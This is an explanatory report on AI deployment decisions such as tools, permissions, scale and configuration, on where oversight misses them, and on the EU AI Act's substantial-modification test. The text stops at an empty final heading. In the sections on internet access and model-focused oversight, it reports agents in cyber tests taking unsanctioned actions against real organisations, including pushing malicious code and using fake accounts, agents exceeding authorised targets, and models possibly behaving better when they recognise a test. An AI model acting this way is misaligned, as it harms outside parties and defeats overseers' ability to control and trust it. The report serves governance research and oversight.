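# Which AI deployment decisions, such as tool access and permissions, fall outside current oversight

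## What is a deployment decision, and when is one overseen?

A deployment decision is a choice about how to use an existing AI model: which tools it can call, what it may do with them, how many copies run at once, and what instructions and safeguards they run under. A company trains, tests and releases each version of a model roughly once, but decisions about its use continue for as long as anyone runs it. For example, a bank might connect the model to its payment system, or a hospital that already lets it read patients' notes might let it write them too. The trained network is unchanged, but its mistakes can now have effects that they could not have had before.

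Governments and companies oversee AI mainly before a release, through assessments and other duties, and after an accident, through reports, investigations and lawsuits. Many deployment decisions happen at other times. Many of these matter very little, and a regulator does not need to review every change of wording in a chatbot's instructions. Others let a system spend money or delete records, but they can be made in much the same way, by editing a settings file or ticking a box.

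### The parts of a deployed system

The model is the trained network on its own. An AI system is the model together with its instructions, tools, software and safeguards. An AI agent is a system that chooses and carries out steps using tools, whereas a plain chatbot only produces text. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) for organisations that use agents, lists eight parts of an agent: the model, its instructions, its memory, its ability to plan, its tools, the protocols that connect it to tools and other agents, the controls on it, and the logs of what it did. Training fixes most of what the model can do, but people can change almost all the other parts within hours.

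A tool is a function that an agent can call to read, analyse or alter something outside itself. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) gives the example of ChatGPT accessing a user's Google Drive. It can reach the files through a dedicated Drive tool that the user switches on, a browser tool plus the user's login, or a tool that runs code plus an access token. Access therefore depends on both the tool and the permission, which is what the system may do with the tool or resource. The credential the system holds (a password, key or token) usually determines the permission.

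A system's affordances are everything it can do in its surroundings because of its tools, permissions and resources. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) uses the term more narrowly and counts permissions separately. Its advice to consider every action an affordance would make possible, not only the intended one, applies under either definition.

Several parties make deployment decisions. The developer, which EU law calls the provider, builds the model or system. The deployer is the organisation that uses it in its own work, and individual users are at the end of the chain. A platform company, a software vendor and tool makers may also come between the developer and the users. One organisation can hold several of these roles at once.

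### Tools, permissions, scale and configuration

Whoever builds an agent usually chooses its first tools, and users add more by connecting the agent to their mail or calendar. The choice comes up again whenever somebody publishes a useful tool. Stein, of the UK AI Security Institute, collected 177,436 tools created between November 2024 and February 2026, about 11,000 a month. They came from public servers that follow the Model Context Protocol, the dominant open standard for connecting agents to tools. Over those months, tools that act on something outside the agent, by editing a file or sending a payment, rose from 27% to 65% of downloads. The other tools only read or analyse. Stein used downloads as a proxy for use and could not see whether anyone called a tool after downloading it.

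AI companies, office-software firms, a bank and open-source programmers have written the tools, so a tool's author is often neither the developer nor the deployer of the agent that calls it. A short list of tools can also understate what an agent can do, because a single entry, control of a computer and browser, lets the agent do anything a person could do with them.

An administrator at the deployer grants most permissions, issuing a credential when the system is installed and often another when a task fails because the system lacks access. Users also grant permissions each time they log an agent in to their own accounts. IMDA's rule of thumb is that users should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves.

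Agents also take part in deployment decisions. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an Anthropic study that draws partly on its coding agent Claude Code, found that requests for missing credentials, tokens or access made up 12% of the reasons the agent stopped work on its own. A person still has to approve such a request, but the agent chooses when to make it and how to word it. An agent can also start other agents and delegate parts of a task to them. IMDA warns that current identity systems, which mostly assume a single individual with a fixed set of rights, handle this poorly.

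It is often hard to find anyone who decided the scale of a deployment, meaning the number of users, copies or simultaneous agents. An engineer sets a ceiling on capacity, and demand determines the scale below it. Anthropic says the number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February 2026. Some deployers do treat scale as a decision. GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, began in October 2025 by giving coding agents only to its own staff, on less critical systems and without outside tools. It planned to extend them to other agencies and later to contractors. More copies can do more work, but they can also make the same mistake at the same time. Stein mentions that many banking agents could withdraw money at once, but adds that harms of this sort are still mostly theoretical.

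Configuration covers the settings that change behaviour without retraining: the system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before any user's message), the model version, memory, computing effort per task, and which safeguards are on. The developer releases new versions and sets the defaults, the deployer writes the prompt, and users change whatever the product allows. Some of these changes happen a few times a year and others every session. In one of IMDA's case studies, the PwC Singapore team that built a report-drafting agent watches for model changes and puts updates through the firm's normal change procedure, so that end users do not have to handle them.

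Approval is the setting with the best data. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but the user can turn this off. New users used full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and users who had run 750 sessions used it in more than 40%. The agent's tools and permissions may be the same either way, but with auto-approval nobody looks at an action before it happens. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, and Anthropic takes this as a sign that they are still watching. That seems plausible, but a count of interruptions does not show how many came in time, and Anthropic is describing its own product.

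### Control and oversight

People use "oversight" to mean anything from clicking an approval button to passing a law. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) reviewed the literature on supervision, mostly from outside AI, and found that writers often confuse oversight with control. They define the two separately and use "supervision" to cover both. Control consists of the operational measures, technical or managerial, that people take before or during use to prevent a failure, such as a sandbox, a spending limit or an employee who must approve a payment. Oversight either reviews what happened or takes place at the level of management and policy, and it works by detecting failures, repairing them and changing incentives. Manheim and Homewood also point out that oversight alone doesn't prevent failures. For example, testers who find a flaw before launch still need somebody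 to change the system.

In the rest of this report, "oversight" has that second meaning, with an emphasis on governance. Permissions and approval buttons are controls. Oversight concerns the people who set those controls, and whether anyone else can find out what they chose, judge it against some rule and have it changed. A company can have excellent controls but no oversight of the decision to loosen them.

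Advance rules (ex ante oversight) are duties that a company must meet before it releases or changes a system. After-the-fact review (ex post oversight) includes incident reports, investigations, audits and lawsuits. Both work best with a discrete event. An advance rule needs a due date and a fixed version of the system to apply to, and a release provides both. A review usually needs a trigger, such as an accident, which leaves a date, an injured party and perhaps some records. An engineer can widen a system's permissions without a release or an accident, which makes both kinds of oversight harder to apply.

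*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes a hypothetical system that a company uses internally. The company assesses it in January, then alters it every day in February with more training, new tools and new workflows. By March the system may be able to do a good deal more, yet the company can call each alteration immaterial. Incident reports do not fill this gap, because they show regulators the failure but not the ordinary operation that led up to it. Kwon and Casper think the problem is worse for internal systems than for public products, because outside customers want stable versions, and users, journalists and competitors notice when a product changes. Their argument holds for a new model but much less for credentials, which customers of a public product cannot see either.

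Manheim and Homewood argue that reviewing a decision afterwards still gives managers a reason to take care, helps prevent a repeat and warns other firms, provided that somebody detects the failure. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) takes the stricter view, by analogy with data protection law, that a policy of reviewing an agent's decisions is not enough and the organisation has to limit by technical means what the agent can do. It concedes that researchers are still working out how to correct an autonomous system that misbehaves.

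### Five questions

Five questions settle whether anyone oversees a particular decision.

1. Is the system in scope? Rules cover certain models, uses or organisations. If a rule does not cover the system, no change to it matters under that rule, however large.
2. Does the change trigger a duty? Covered systems change all the time, so a rule needs a materiality test, meaning some way to tell which changes are large enough to call for a new assessment or a report.
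3. Who judges that it does? The engineer who wants the change, the risk department and a regulator may apply the same test and get different results.
4. Does anyone outside the company learn of it? This could be a regulator, an auditor, a business partner or the public.
5. Can anyone stop or reverse it? That takes authority, and also a switch that works.

Later answers on the list can be "yes" even when the first is "no". For example, where no AI law applies, a payment company might still notice a jump in refunds and have a contract that lets it step in.

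### An invented example

A hypothetical online shop buys a customer-service assistant from a software vendor, who built it on another company's model. At launch, the assistant can only answer questions and read orders. The shop's staff test it and write a short risk assessment, in which they name a wrong answer as the worst likely outcome and plan for an employee to read the complaints each morning.

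In the first month, customers complain about slow refunds, so the product manager connects a refund tool with a limit of £40 per order. In the second month, the tool fails on orders in an older database. An engineer fixes this before the weekend by giving the assistant the operations team's shared administrator credential, which also allows changes to prices, addresses and the refund limit. In the third month, the vendor moves its customers to a newer model, and the operations team raises the number of simultaneous copies from 20 to 200 because a sale is coming. These are decisions about tools, permissions, configuration and scale, and everyone involved had a sensible reason.

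Suppose that a fault makes each copy issue one wrong £40 refund an hour through a twelve-hour night. Twenty copies lose £9,600, and 200 copies lose £96,000. The administrator credential also means that £40 is no longer a firm limit. Reading the complaints each morning was a reasonable check on wrong answers, but customers who receive money they did not ask for rarely complain. When the use of a system changes, its operators have to review how they supervise it. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a driverless car whose fallback relies on a passenger taking the wheel, which is no use once the car carries children.

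Whether a rule covers the assistant depends on how the rule defines its scope. A rule based on the model's capability probably applies to the developer and not the shop. If the rule is based on purpose, someone has to decide whether answering questions and paying out money are the same purpose. Laws on payments, consumer rights or personal data might apply even if they don't mention AI. The answer could differ for the shop, the vendor and the developer.

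Whether changes trigger a new review depends largely on the baseline. Each change is small compared with last week's system, but together they are a large departure from the system in the risk assessment. European law applies a "substantial modification" test to changes that nobody planned for in the original assessment. IMDA advises deployers to define their own triggers and sort changes by risk: a light review for a reworded prompt, a full review for a model update or more autonomy, and an immediate new risk assessment for critical changes that affect high-stakes decisions. Its examples of technical triggers are model updates and tool modifications, which would cover the new model and probably the refund tool. The list is open-ended, but it does not include a shared credential or a tenfold increase in copies.

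The engineer who judged the credential most likely didn't notice that there was anything to judge. The vendor judged the new model without ever hearing about the credential, and nobody was responsible for looking at all four changes together. Companies can do better. Dayos, an automation firm in another of IMDA's case studies, scored every type of internal IT request by how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically check each step. It also kept its agent away from permission changes altogether. But Dayos still judged its own scores. Kwon and Casper read recent laws on the most capable models as leaving companies similar discretion, because the company largely decides which changes are material.

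Outside the shop, customers will notice the refunds but not the credential. The model's developer may see individual requests but not the system that sends them. Anthropic reports that it cannot reliably link its customers' separate requests into one session or observe any human review further downstream. Published records do not necessarily fill these gaps. According to *Beyond accuracy* (2026), which deals with AI in public services, a transparency record may leave the model version blank for an off-the-shelf tool, and a reader could not tell that one model had replaced another.

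The shop can disconnect the refund tool or cut the number of copies in minutes, though running fewer copies means longer queues. Changing the shared credential would lock out the operations team, so someone will want to delay it. IMDA recommends giving each agent its own identity, which avoids this problem. The shop can return to the older model only if the vendor still offers it.

Undoing the effects is a separate task. Anthropic had Claude classify nearly a million tool calls by its customers, and only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. That is encouraging, but Claude judged each call in isolation, and the percentage of irreversible calls is a poor guide to the effects of a fault that repeats 2,400 times in a night. The shop could in principle ask 2,400 customers to return the money. The country, the sector and the contracts determine whether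 a regulator, a court or the payment company could order any of these steps, and none of the three can act until it learns of the problem.

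## How much does a change of tools, permissions or settings matter?

It is easy to predict that ten times as many copies of the shop's assistant will issue ten times as many wrong refunds. Other changes are much harder to predict. A new memory setting or a reworded instruction might have almost no effect, or it might turn a system that usually fails at a task into one that nearly always succeeds. Researchers have measured some of these effects while keeping the model the same, and the effects vary enormously in size.

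### Memory and computing effort

The largest measured effect comes from puzzle games. In the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, an AI agent plays unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with two harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that feeds it information and passes on its moves. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness.

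ARC Prize used the same model and the same set of games both times. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model chooses which notes to carry forward as it plays. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's private reasoning from one request to the next, and it condenses long conversations (OpenAI calls this compaction). So the difference is mostly one of memory. The two headline scores also come from different levels of reasoning effort, "max" and "high", but ARC Prize published results for every level, along with the cost of each run:

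| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Difference in points | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 | $38,000 | $21,000 |
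| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 | $50,000 | $23,000 |

With effort held equal, the Provider Adapter scores about 36 points higher than the Standard harness at the effort level at the top of the table, and just over 80 points higher at "low". Effort matters a great deal in the Standard harness and hardly at all in the Provider Adapter, although the Provider Adapter's scores are so close to 100% that there is little room for a difference to show. An engineer who measured the effect of effort in one harness would therefore be wrong about the other, which is a problem for any company that reviews changes one at a time. Spending is also a poor warning sign, because the run with the better score cost less at every effort level.

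OpenAI had already seen a similar effect with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness at the time discarded the model's reasoning after each move and dropped the oldest parts of long games. OpenAI switched on retained reasoning and compaction, which it already uses in ChatGPT and its coding product Codex. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own results with Astra also suggest that such settings can raise them.

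These scores show that an assessor who tested the model in a minimal harness could badly underestimate what the product customers use can do. They don't measure danger, because the benchmark scores how efficiently a model plays harmless puzzle games compared with people.

More computation can also make up for a weaker model. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) cites a technique for combining many attempts that brought Qwen3-4B, a small open model, level with larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. It also notes that DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write). ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reports that the UK AI Security Institute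 (AISI) capped one set of cyber tests at 2.5 million tokens, used up to 100 million in experiments, and thought that higher limits could raise performance. The cap makes models easier to compare, but a well-funded customer can use more tokens than the cap allows.

There is less evidence on tools. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a third harness with a sandbox for running code, where it wrote its own map readers, search programs and planners for each game. ARC Prize treats the results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, and gives no figure for how much the tools added.

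### Instructions and output format

Most deployed systems do more routine work. *Beyond accuracy*, the study of AI in public services, had GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions from Prime Minister's Questions into 21 policy topics, then compared its labels with those of human coders. The 17 original configurations varied the guidance in the prompt, whether the model reasoned before answering, the output format, the sampling settings and, in one case, the provider. Most of the raw data was lost with the cloud environment that stored it, and usable results survive for only eight configurations, all of them using GPT-4o. The study therefore has no results on sampling or a change of provider.

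Accuracy ranged only from 68.2% to 70.3% across those eight configurations, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Yet 24.3% of the questions received different labels depending on the configuration. Some of that variation is noise, since two runs with identical settings differed on 2.8% of labels on average. But each alternative configuration differed from the default on between 5.0% and 11.6% of labels, so a reasonable change of setup came with roughly two to four times the disagreement between identical runs. This comparison is a little uncertain, because the identical runs took place about five months after the others and OpenAI may have updated the model in between.

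For many purposes, the choice of configuration would not matter much. The same five topics were the most common every time, although the top two swapped places in three configurations. The effect on human review is more worrying. The study applied a hypothetical rule that sends an output to a person if the model's confidence score falls below 0.99. The rule flagged 36.0% of outputs with the default settings, but only 0.9% when the prompt told the model to reason step by step. On 1,200 questions, that would mean 11 checks instead of about 430. Accuracy hardly changed, so a manager who monitored accuracy would not have noticed the drop in human checks.

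This result may come from a flaw in the procedure, which may take the confidence score from a point before the final answer when the model reasons first. A better-designed procedure might not fail in this way. But an engineer could make this kind of mistake when rewording a prompt, and the written rule would stay the same.

The second half of the study examined 37 documents that set out what public bodies and their suppliers should do, 19 from the UK and 18 from the EU. Both groups call for testing before use, monitoring, and retesting when a system changes, but they mostly let organisations choose the measure and the pass mark. A guide by several national audit offices recommends running the same prompt several times, and the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to perform consistently, but neither specifies a statistic for agreement between runs. A public body that reported only accuracy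 could therefore switch between any of the eight configurations and publish nearly the same accuracy figure.

*Beyond accuracy* suggests keeping a short record of the model version and configuration tested, the cases excluded, the rule for human review and the person responsible. Such a record would have shown the review problem if somebody had updated it after changing the prompt. Nobody has yet tested whether these records work, and the study covers what the documents require, not what public bodies do.

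### Grok's instructions in 2025

xAI twice attributed public failures of its chatbot Grok to changes in the software and instructions around the model. In May 2025, Grok's account on the social network X began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated posts. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to the system prompt, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and had got around the company's review process for prompts. It promised to publish its prompts, to prevent employees from changing them without review, and to set up a round-the-clock monitoring team.

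In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. xAI apologised and said the cause was an update to code upstream of the bot, not the underlying language model. It said the update had been live for 16 hours and had made Grok echo users' extremist posts. The company singled out instructions to match the tone of the post Grok was answering and not to worry about offending politically correct people.

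These are xAI's explanations of its own failures, and outsiders could not rerun the same system with the old instructions. A different model given the changed instructions might have behaved better. Still, if xAI's account is right, it took only hours and no retraining for a few sentences to change what a widely used product said in public. The second failure came less than two months after the company promised stricter review.

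### Internet access and safeguards

AISI ran the tests that come closest to showing how much permissions matter. In July 2026 it gave seven models cybersecurity challenges on simulated networks, in 122 runs. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI allowed internet access so that agents could download what they needed, and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which normally block dangerous activity. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code accepted into a public software project, but a human maintainer rejected it. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

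AISI does not describe a comparison group with the internet off or the classifiers on. The runs therefore show that such behaviour is possible under these settings, but the figure of 10 in 122 does not measure how much the settings contributed. An agent with no internet connection could not have reached anyone outside. The effect of the missing classifiers is unknown. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, AISI's technical report lists five possible contributing factors, including the internet access and the disabled safeguards.

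Faulty instructions were another factor. In some runs, the prompt mistakenly prohibited the intended solution. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried the forbidden route in 7 of 10 such runs. But AISI says agents also overstepped in some runs where they had everything they needed.

The runs do allow a comparison between models, because all seven had internet access and no classifiers. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35. The other five models took none in their 44 runs combined. The gap is large, but the runs were not fully independent, because one agent left behind material that later agents on the same challenge found and used. This also suggests that the number of agents can matter in ways that testing one alone would not reveal.

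AISI had given earlier models the same internet access and judged the risk acceptable. It says it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved. The permission stayed the same while the model changed, so a procedure that reviews only new permissions would not have prompted a reassessment. AISI says staff must now justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default.

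A system can also have permissions that nobody meant to give it. Anthropic describes four other incidents, all in cyber evaluations built by one partner, in which the evaluators told Claude it had no internet connection, but a misconfiguration had given it one. The cyber safeguards were off in those tests too. An outside reviewer who read only the evaluation plan would have thought Claude had no internet access.

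### Gains that come from outside the model

Goemans and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, use the term "non-model gains" for improvements in capability that don't come from a better base model. They divide these into gains from more computation when the model is used, from the surrounding system (tools, prompts, teams of agents), and from restricted assets such as classified data or specialised hardware. The Astra result came mainly from the surrounding system, with some contribution from extra computation.

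Goemans and colleagues start from how companies manage the risks of their most capable models. A developer tests a model for dangerous abilities before release and adds safeguards to match, which works only if the tests reveal those abilities. After release, thousands of other people combine the model with tools and data that the developer never tried. This costs very little compared with training a model, and combinations that work spread freely. Better models also gain more from complicated setups, so the developer's task becomes harder with each generation. Goemans and colleagues conclude that oversight of systems, agents, companies and cloud providers needs to supplement testing before release.

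They concede that most systems built on a model do not extend its capabilities in any important way, and that ordinary tools and prompts do not change how safe it is. Their paper is also about capability, and permissions often matter for a different reason. The administrator credential in the shop does not make the assistant more capable, but it does make the same mistake more damaging, so a search for new capabilities would miss the credential.

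Rules based on the computing power used in training have a related weakness. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argues that rapid growth in the computing power used at deployment would derail governance that relies on training thresholds. He finds the effects less clear if developers use the extra computing power inside the training process. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, points out that the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations counts training alone and attaches no duty to computing used afterwards. In his illustrative example, which is not based on measurement, repeated attempts at deployment reduce the training needed for a capability a hundredfold. He still thinks the thresholds are useful as a first screen.

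### Would oversight do better to concentrate on the model?

There is a serious case for focusing oversight on models and their developers. Surrounding software can only work with the abilities a model already has. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that many of the most impressive systems, such as Google's Big Sleep, which found a previously unknown software vulnerability, used models at or near the frontier. Wang's *Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026) sets out another argument, that developers know their models best, see dangerous abilities first and can act before those abilities spread. A few companies build the most capable models and a vast number of organisations deploy them, so one good assessment of a model can benefit everyone downstream.

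The results above give this view a fair amount of support. In the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 and Astra 62.7%, a gain of 55 points from changing the model. Changing the harness at maximum effort added 36. (The comparison that spread most widely, 99.9% against 7.8%, changes both at once, as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out.)

Behaviour also varies between models, as it did in AISI's runs. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that, in Anthropic's simulations, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, compared with roughly 80% for the earlier Mythos model. OpenAI says that, in a test it built after its agents attacked the company Hugging Face, Sol went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases and Astra in none. OpenAI mentions that Sol ran without production safeguards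 but doesn't say the same of Astra, so the two figures may not be comparable. Both companies were also testing their own products.

But the argument assumes that a model assessment predicts how the model will behave in use, which is doubtful. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI both found newer models better behaved than Mythos 5. Anthropic thinks improved training may have helped, but AISI cannot rule out that the models recognised a test and acted cautiously. If AISI's worry is correct, some of the improvement could disappear in ordinary use.

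The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* makes a similar point about an earlier model. Anthropic had introduced a 24-hour review before using the model more widely within the company, but the most worrying behaviour appeared only after that review, while use was being monitored. The think tank still considers testing before deployment necessary, but wants the emphasis to shift to staged release, live monitoring and repeated authorisation.

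None of these studies measures how much of the risk comes from the model and how much from its surroundings, and it may not be possible to separate the two cleanly. For example, internet access was acceptable with AISI's older models but dangerous with Mythos 5. Assessing the model first makes sense because it identifies which systems deserve attention. That assessment covers the configuration the assessors tried, and the Astra table shows how much results can differ in another.

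This evidence suggests that not every deployment decision needs review. The changes most worth reviewing are new access to outside people or systems, disabled safeguards, and memory or computing effort well beyond what the assessors used. A reworded prompt usually matters less, unless it affects which outputs a person sees. Wang reaches a similar division of labour, in which developers control the release of dangerous capabilities and deployers have the final say over particular actions. Wang works for a company and is promoting his own scheme for recording such actions, but the division makes practical sense because a developer can test for dangerous abilities, while only the deployer knows which credentials the system holds.

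## When does European law require a changed AI system to be reassessed?

The EU's AI Act requires a new assessment only when somebody makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system. A customer-service assistant does not normally count as high-risk, so if the online shop traded in the EU, it could give its assistant the refund tool and the administrator credential, and run 200 copies of it, without reassessing anything under the Act. The Act does set a test for which changes to a high-risk system are substantial, but the duties that depend on this test start in December 2027 at the earliest, and it is unclear how the test applies to several common changes to an agent.

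### The first assessment

A system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that EU safety law already requires an outside body to inspect, as with many medical devices. It can also be high-risk because its intended purpose appears in Annex III of the Act, a list of uses in areas such as education, employment, credit and policing. The European Commission's *AI Act* web page gives CV-sorting software as an example. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) stresses that the purpose matters here, not the technology. An agent that screens CVs is high-risk and one that summarises meeting notes is not, even if both run on the same model.

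The provider decides the system's intended purpose. According to Mondaq's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk*, the Commission looks for that purpose in the instructions for use, the sales material and the technical documentation. Before selling the system, the provider carries out a conformity assessment to demonstrate that the system meets the Act's requirements, including those on risk management, data, logging, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity.

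For hiring systems and most others in Annex III, Article 43 lets the provider carry out the conformity assessment without an outside inspector. The provider that wants to change a system has therefore often written the baseline for judging the change. Regulators can inspect the documents and disagree, but the provider does not need their approval before making the change.

A provider can decide that a system used in an Annex III area is not high-risk, for instance because it only does preparatory work. In *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, Schnurr (2026) notes that the authorities can overturn this decision, so it matters a lot how well the provider documented its reasons. Schnurr wrote the paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank, in a series that had support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft.

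### What counts as a substantial modification

The definition in Article 3(23) has four elements, and a change must meet all of them:

1. It is a change to an AI system.
2. It happens after the system has gone on the market or into service.
3. The provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment.
4. It affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, or it alters the purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

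The first element is broad enough for most deployment decisions, because tools, instructions and safeguards are all parts of the system.

The second is harder to apply than it looks, because companies often give a few of their users an updated version to compare it with the old one. Schnurr says this could be described either as research on a new version or as deployment of a modified system, and only deployment can lead to a new assessment.

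The third element gives the provider a lot of influence. Schnurr describes how many possible changes to cover in the first assessment as a strategic choice. Covering many requires more testing, but the provider can then make those changes later without starting again. If it covers only a few, someone, possibly the customer, will have to reassess the system more often.

A change meets the fourth element if it either gives the system a new purpose, even if the software stays the same, or affects the system's compliance. The legal text only requires compliance to be "affected", so on a literal reading an improvement in compliance might count too.

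Under Article 43(4), a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, whether the provider sells the modified system to others or the current customer keeps using it. Under the same paragraph, changes to a system that continues to learn after it goes on the market, and to its performance, do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and recorded them in the technical documentation. This exemption is similar to the change plans that regulators accept for medical devices.

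The exemption does not mention manual updates, but Article 3(23) already excludes any change the provider foresaw, so a planned manual update can also avoid reassessment. It is less clear how precise the plan must be. A plan that said "We may change the model from time to time" would cover almost anything. For learning systems, Recital 128 of the Act requires the provider to have assessed the changes as well as determined them, so such a vague plan should not be enough.

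The idea of a substantial modification comes from older EU law on product safety. The Commission's Blue Guide, a non-binding handbook that national authorities rely on heavily, has a three-part test for software. An update creates a new product if:

- it modifies the original functions, type or performance in a way the first risk assessment did not anticipate,
- it changes the nature of the hazard or raises the level of risk, and
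- somebody makes the modified product available or puts it into service.

Even then, Schnurr adds, the manufacturer does not have to repeat tests on aspects that the update did not affect. Updates that do not affect compliance can count as maintenance.

The two tests mostly match, but the Blue Guide's requires a new or greater risk, while Article 3(23) requires only an effect on compliance or a new purpose. The third part of the Blue Guide's test is also better suited to a patch a manufacturer ships to customers than to an agent whose settings change while it runs. For high-risk AI, Article 43(4) removes much of this difficulty because it doesn't depend on anyone supplying the system again.

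### Five changes to a hiring agent

Schnurr's main example is a system that a retailer buys to rank applicants for entry-level shop jobs. An agent version of this system could read applications, rank them and draft replies, while a recruiter approves every rejection.

In Schnurr's version, the HR department later uses the system to evaluate existing employees for promotion, gives it their performance reviews and attendance data, and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates. He thinks this is likely to be a substantial modification if the first assessment did not anticipate it. The change to promotion decisions is among the most settled cases in this area, because promotion is a separate use in Annex III and Schnurr assumes that a move from one listed use to another is substantial. The five changes below do not alter the system's purpose, so whether they are substantial depends on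 whether they affect compliance.

Adding a tool may or may not be a substantial modification. A calendar connection for booking interviews probably changes little, and it would be exempt anyway if the vendor's assessment covered it. The video tool gives the agent a new basis for judging people, and new ways to be biased. Schnurr writes that adding functions that let a system use outside tools and act more autonomously may affect compliance. So an unplanned tool can clearly be a substantial modification, though how much it has to add is disputed.

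European law is less clear about whether a change in permissions requires reassessment. Schnurr lists tools, data sources, prompts, safeguards and human oversight among the changes that may matter, but does not name permissions. Widening a system's permissions can still count under the requirements on cybersecurity and human oversight. Nannini and colleagues argue that the cybersecurity requirement obliges providers to enforce limits outside the model, for example by giving an agent that summarises email no function for sending it.

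If the retailer lets the hiring agent send rejections itself, the ranking stays the same, but the recruiter no longer sees a rejection before the applicant does. This change very probably affects compliance with Article 14, on human oversight, unless the vendor had already assessed the system for use this way. Letting the agent read one more folder of applications probably does not affect compliance. The Act gives no rule for the cases in between.

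The system prompt raises a similar problem. Schnurr's list includes revised prompts that unlock new capabilities, but most edits are more modest. In one of his variants, the HR department uses the vendor's settings page to adjust the scoring weights and lower the cut-off for the shortlist. This changes no code or training data but may change the risks, and Schnurr leaves open whether it requires reassessment. An instruction to prefer applicants without career breaks would be similar, since it could disadvantage parents, but an instruction to make rejection letters more polite would not matter.

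These cases can be hard to tell apart by reading the prompt. In *Beyond accuracy*, a harmless-looking instruction removed nearly all the human checks.

Schnurr also leaves open whether replacing the underlying model, seemingly the most obvious modification, requires reassessment. In his example, the vendor installs a newer general-purpose model that significantly affects the system's accuracy. He says the answer depends on whether the first assessment anticipated the update or the exemption for learning systems applies. The exemption seems a poor fit, because a system does not "learn" when its vendor installs a different model. *Recital 128* also gives a change of software architecture as an example of a change that can require a new assessment, and a new model is at least comparable. The case for reassessment is therefore strong if accuracy changes significantly and the first assessment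 did not anticipate the change. A small version update that stays within documented limits is closer to maintenance.

Running ten times as many identical agents probably doesn't require reassessment, because it doesn't obviously change the system. However, two recruiters who then have to approve ten times as many rejections may stop reading them, in which case the human oversight that the vendor assessed no longer exists in practice. The closest case Schnurr discusses is a company that extends the system from entry-level jobs to every role it advertises, which he also considers ambiguous.

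Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, argues that the Act has a test for whether a system remains the same over time, but no test of its own for whether two copies or configurations running at the same time are the same system. If one branch of the retailer gives its copy an extra tool, it is unclear how far the evidence from the original assessment applies to that copy.

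These answers treat each change separately. Article 3(23) uses the initial assessment as its baseline, which should make it harder to disguise a large change as a series of small ones, but it defines a modification as "a change" and does not mention a series of changes. Schnurr suggests checking periodically whether small updates have added up to a substantial modification. He would otherwise leave routine updates alone, and he warns that the check would raise compliance costs.

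A change to one system can also affect another. In another example from Schnurr, a hospital uses one vendor's system to score patients' risk before surgery and a second vendor's system to monitor them afterwards. The second system's alarm thresholds depend on the risk score. The first vendor recalibrates its scores under a plan it declared in advance, so it has probably made no substantial modification. The second system may now perform worse, even though nobody has changed it.

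### What the Commission has published

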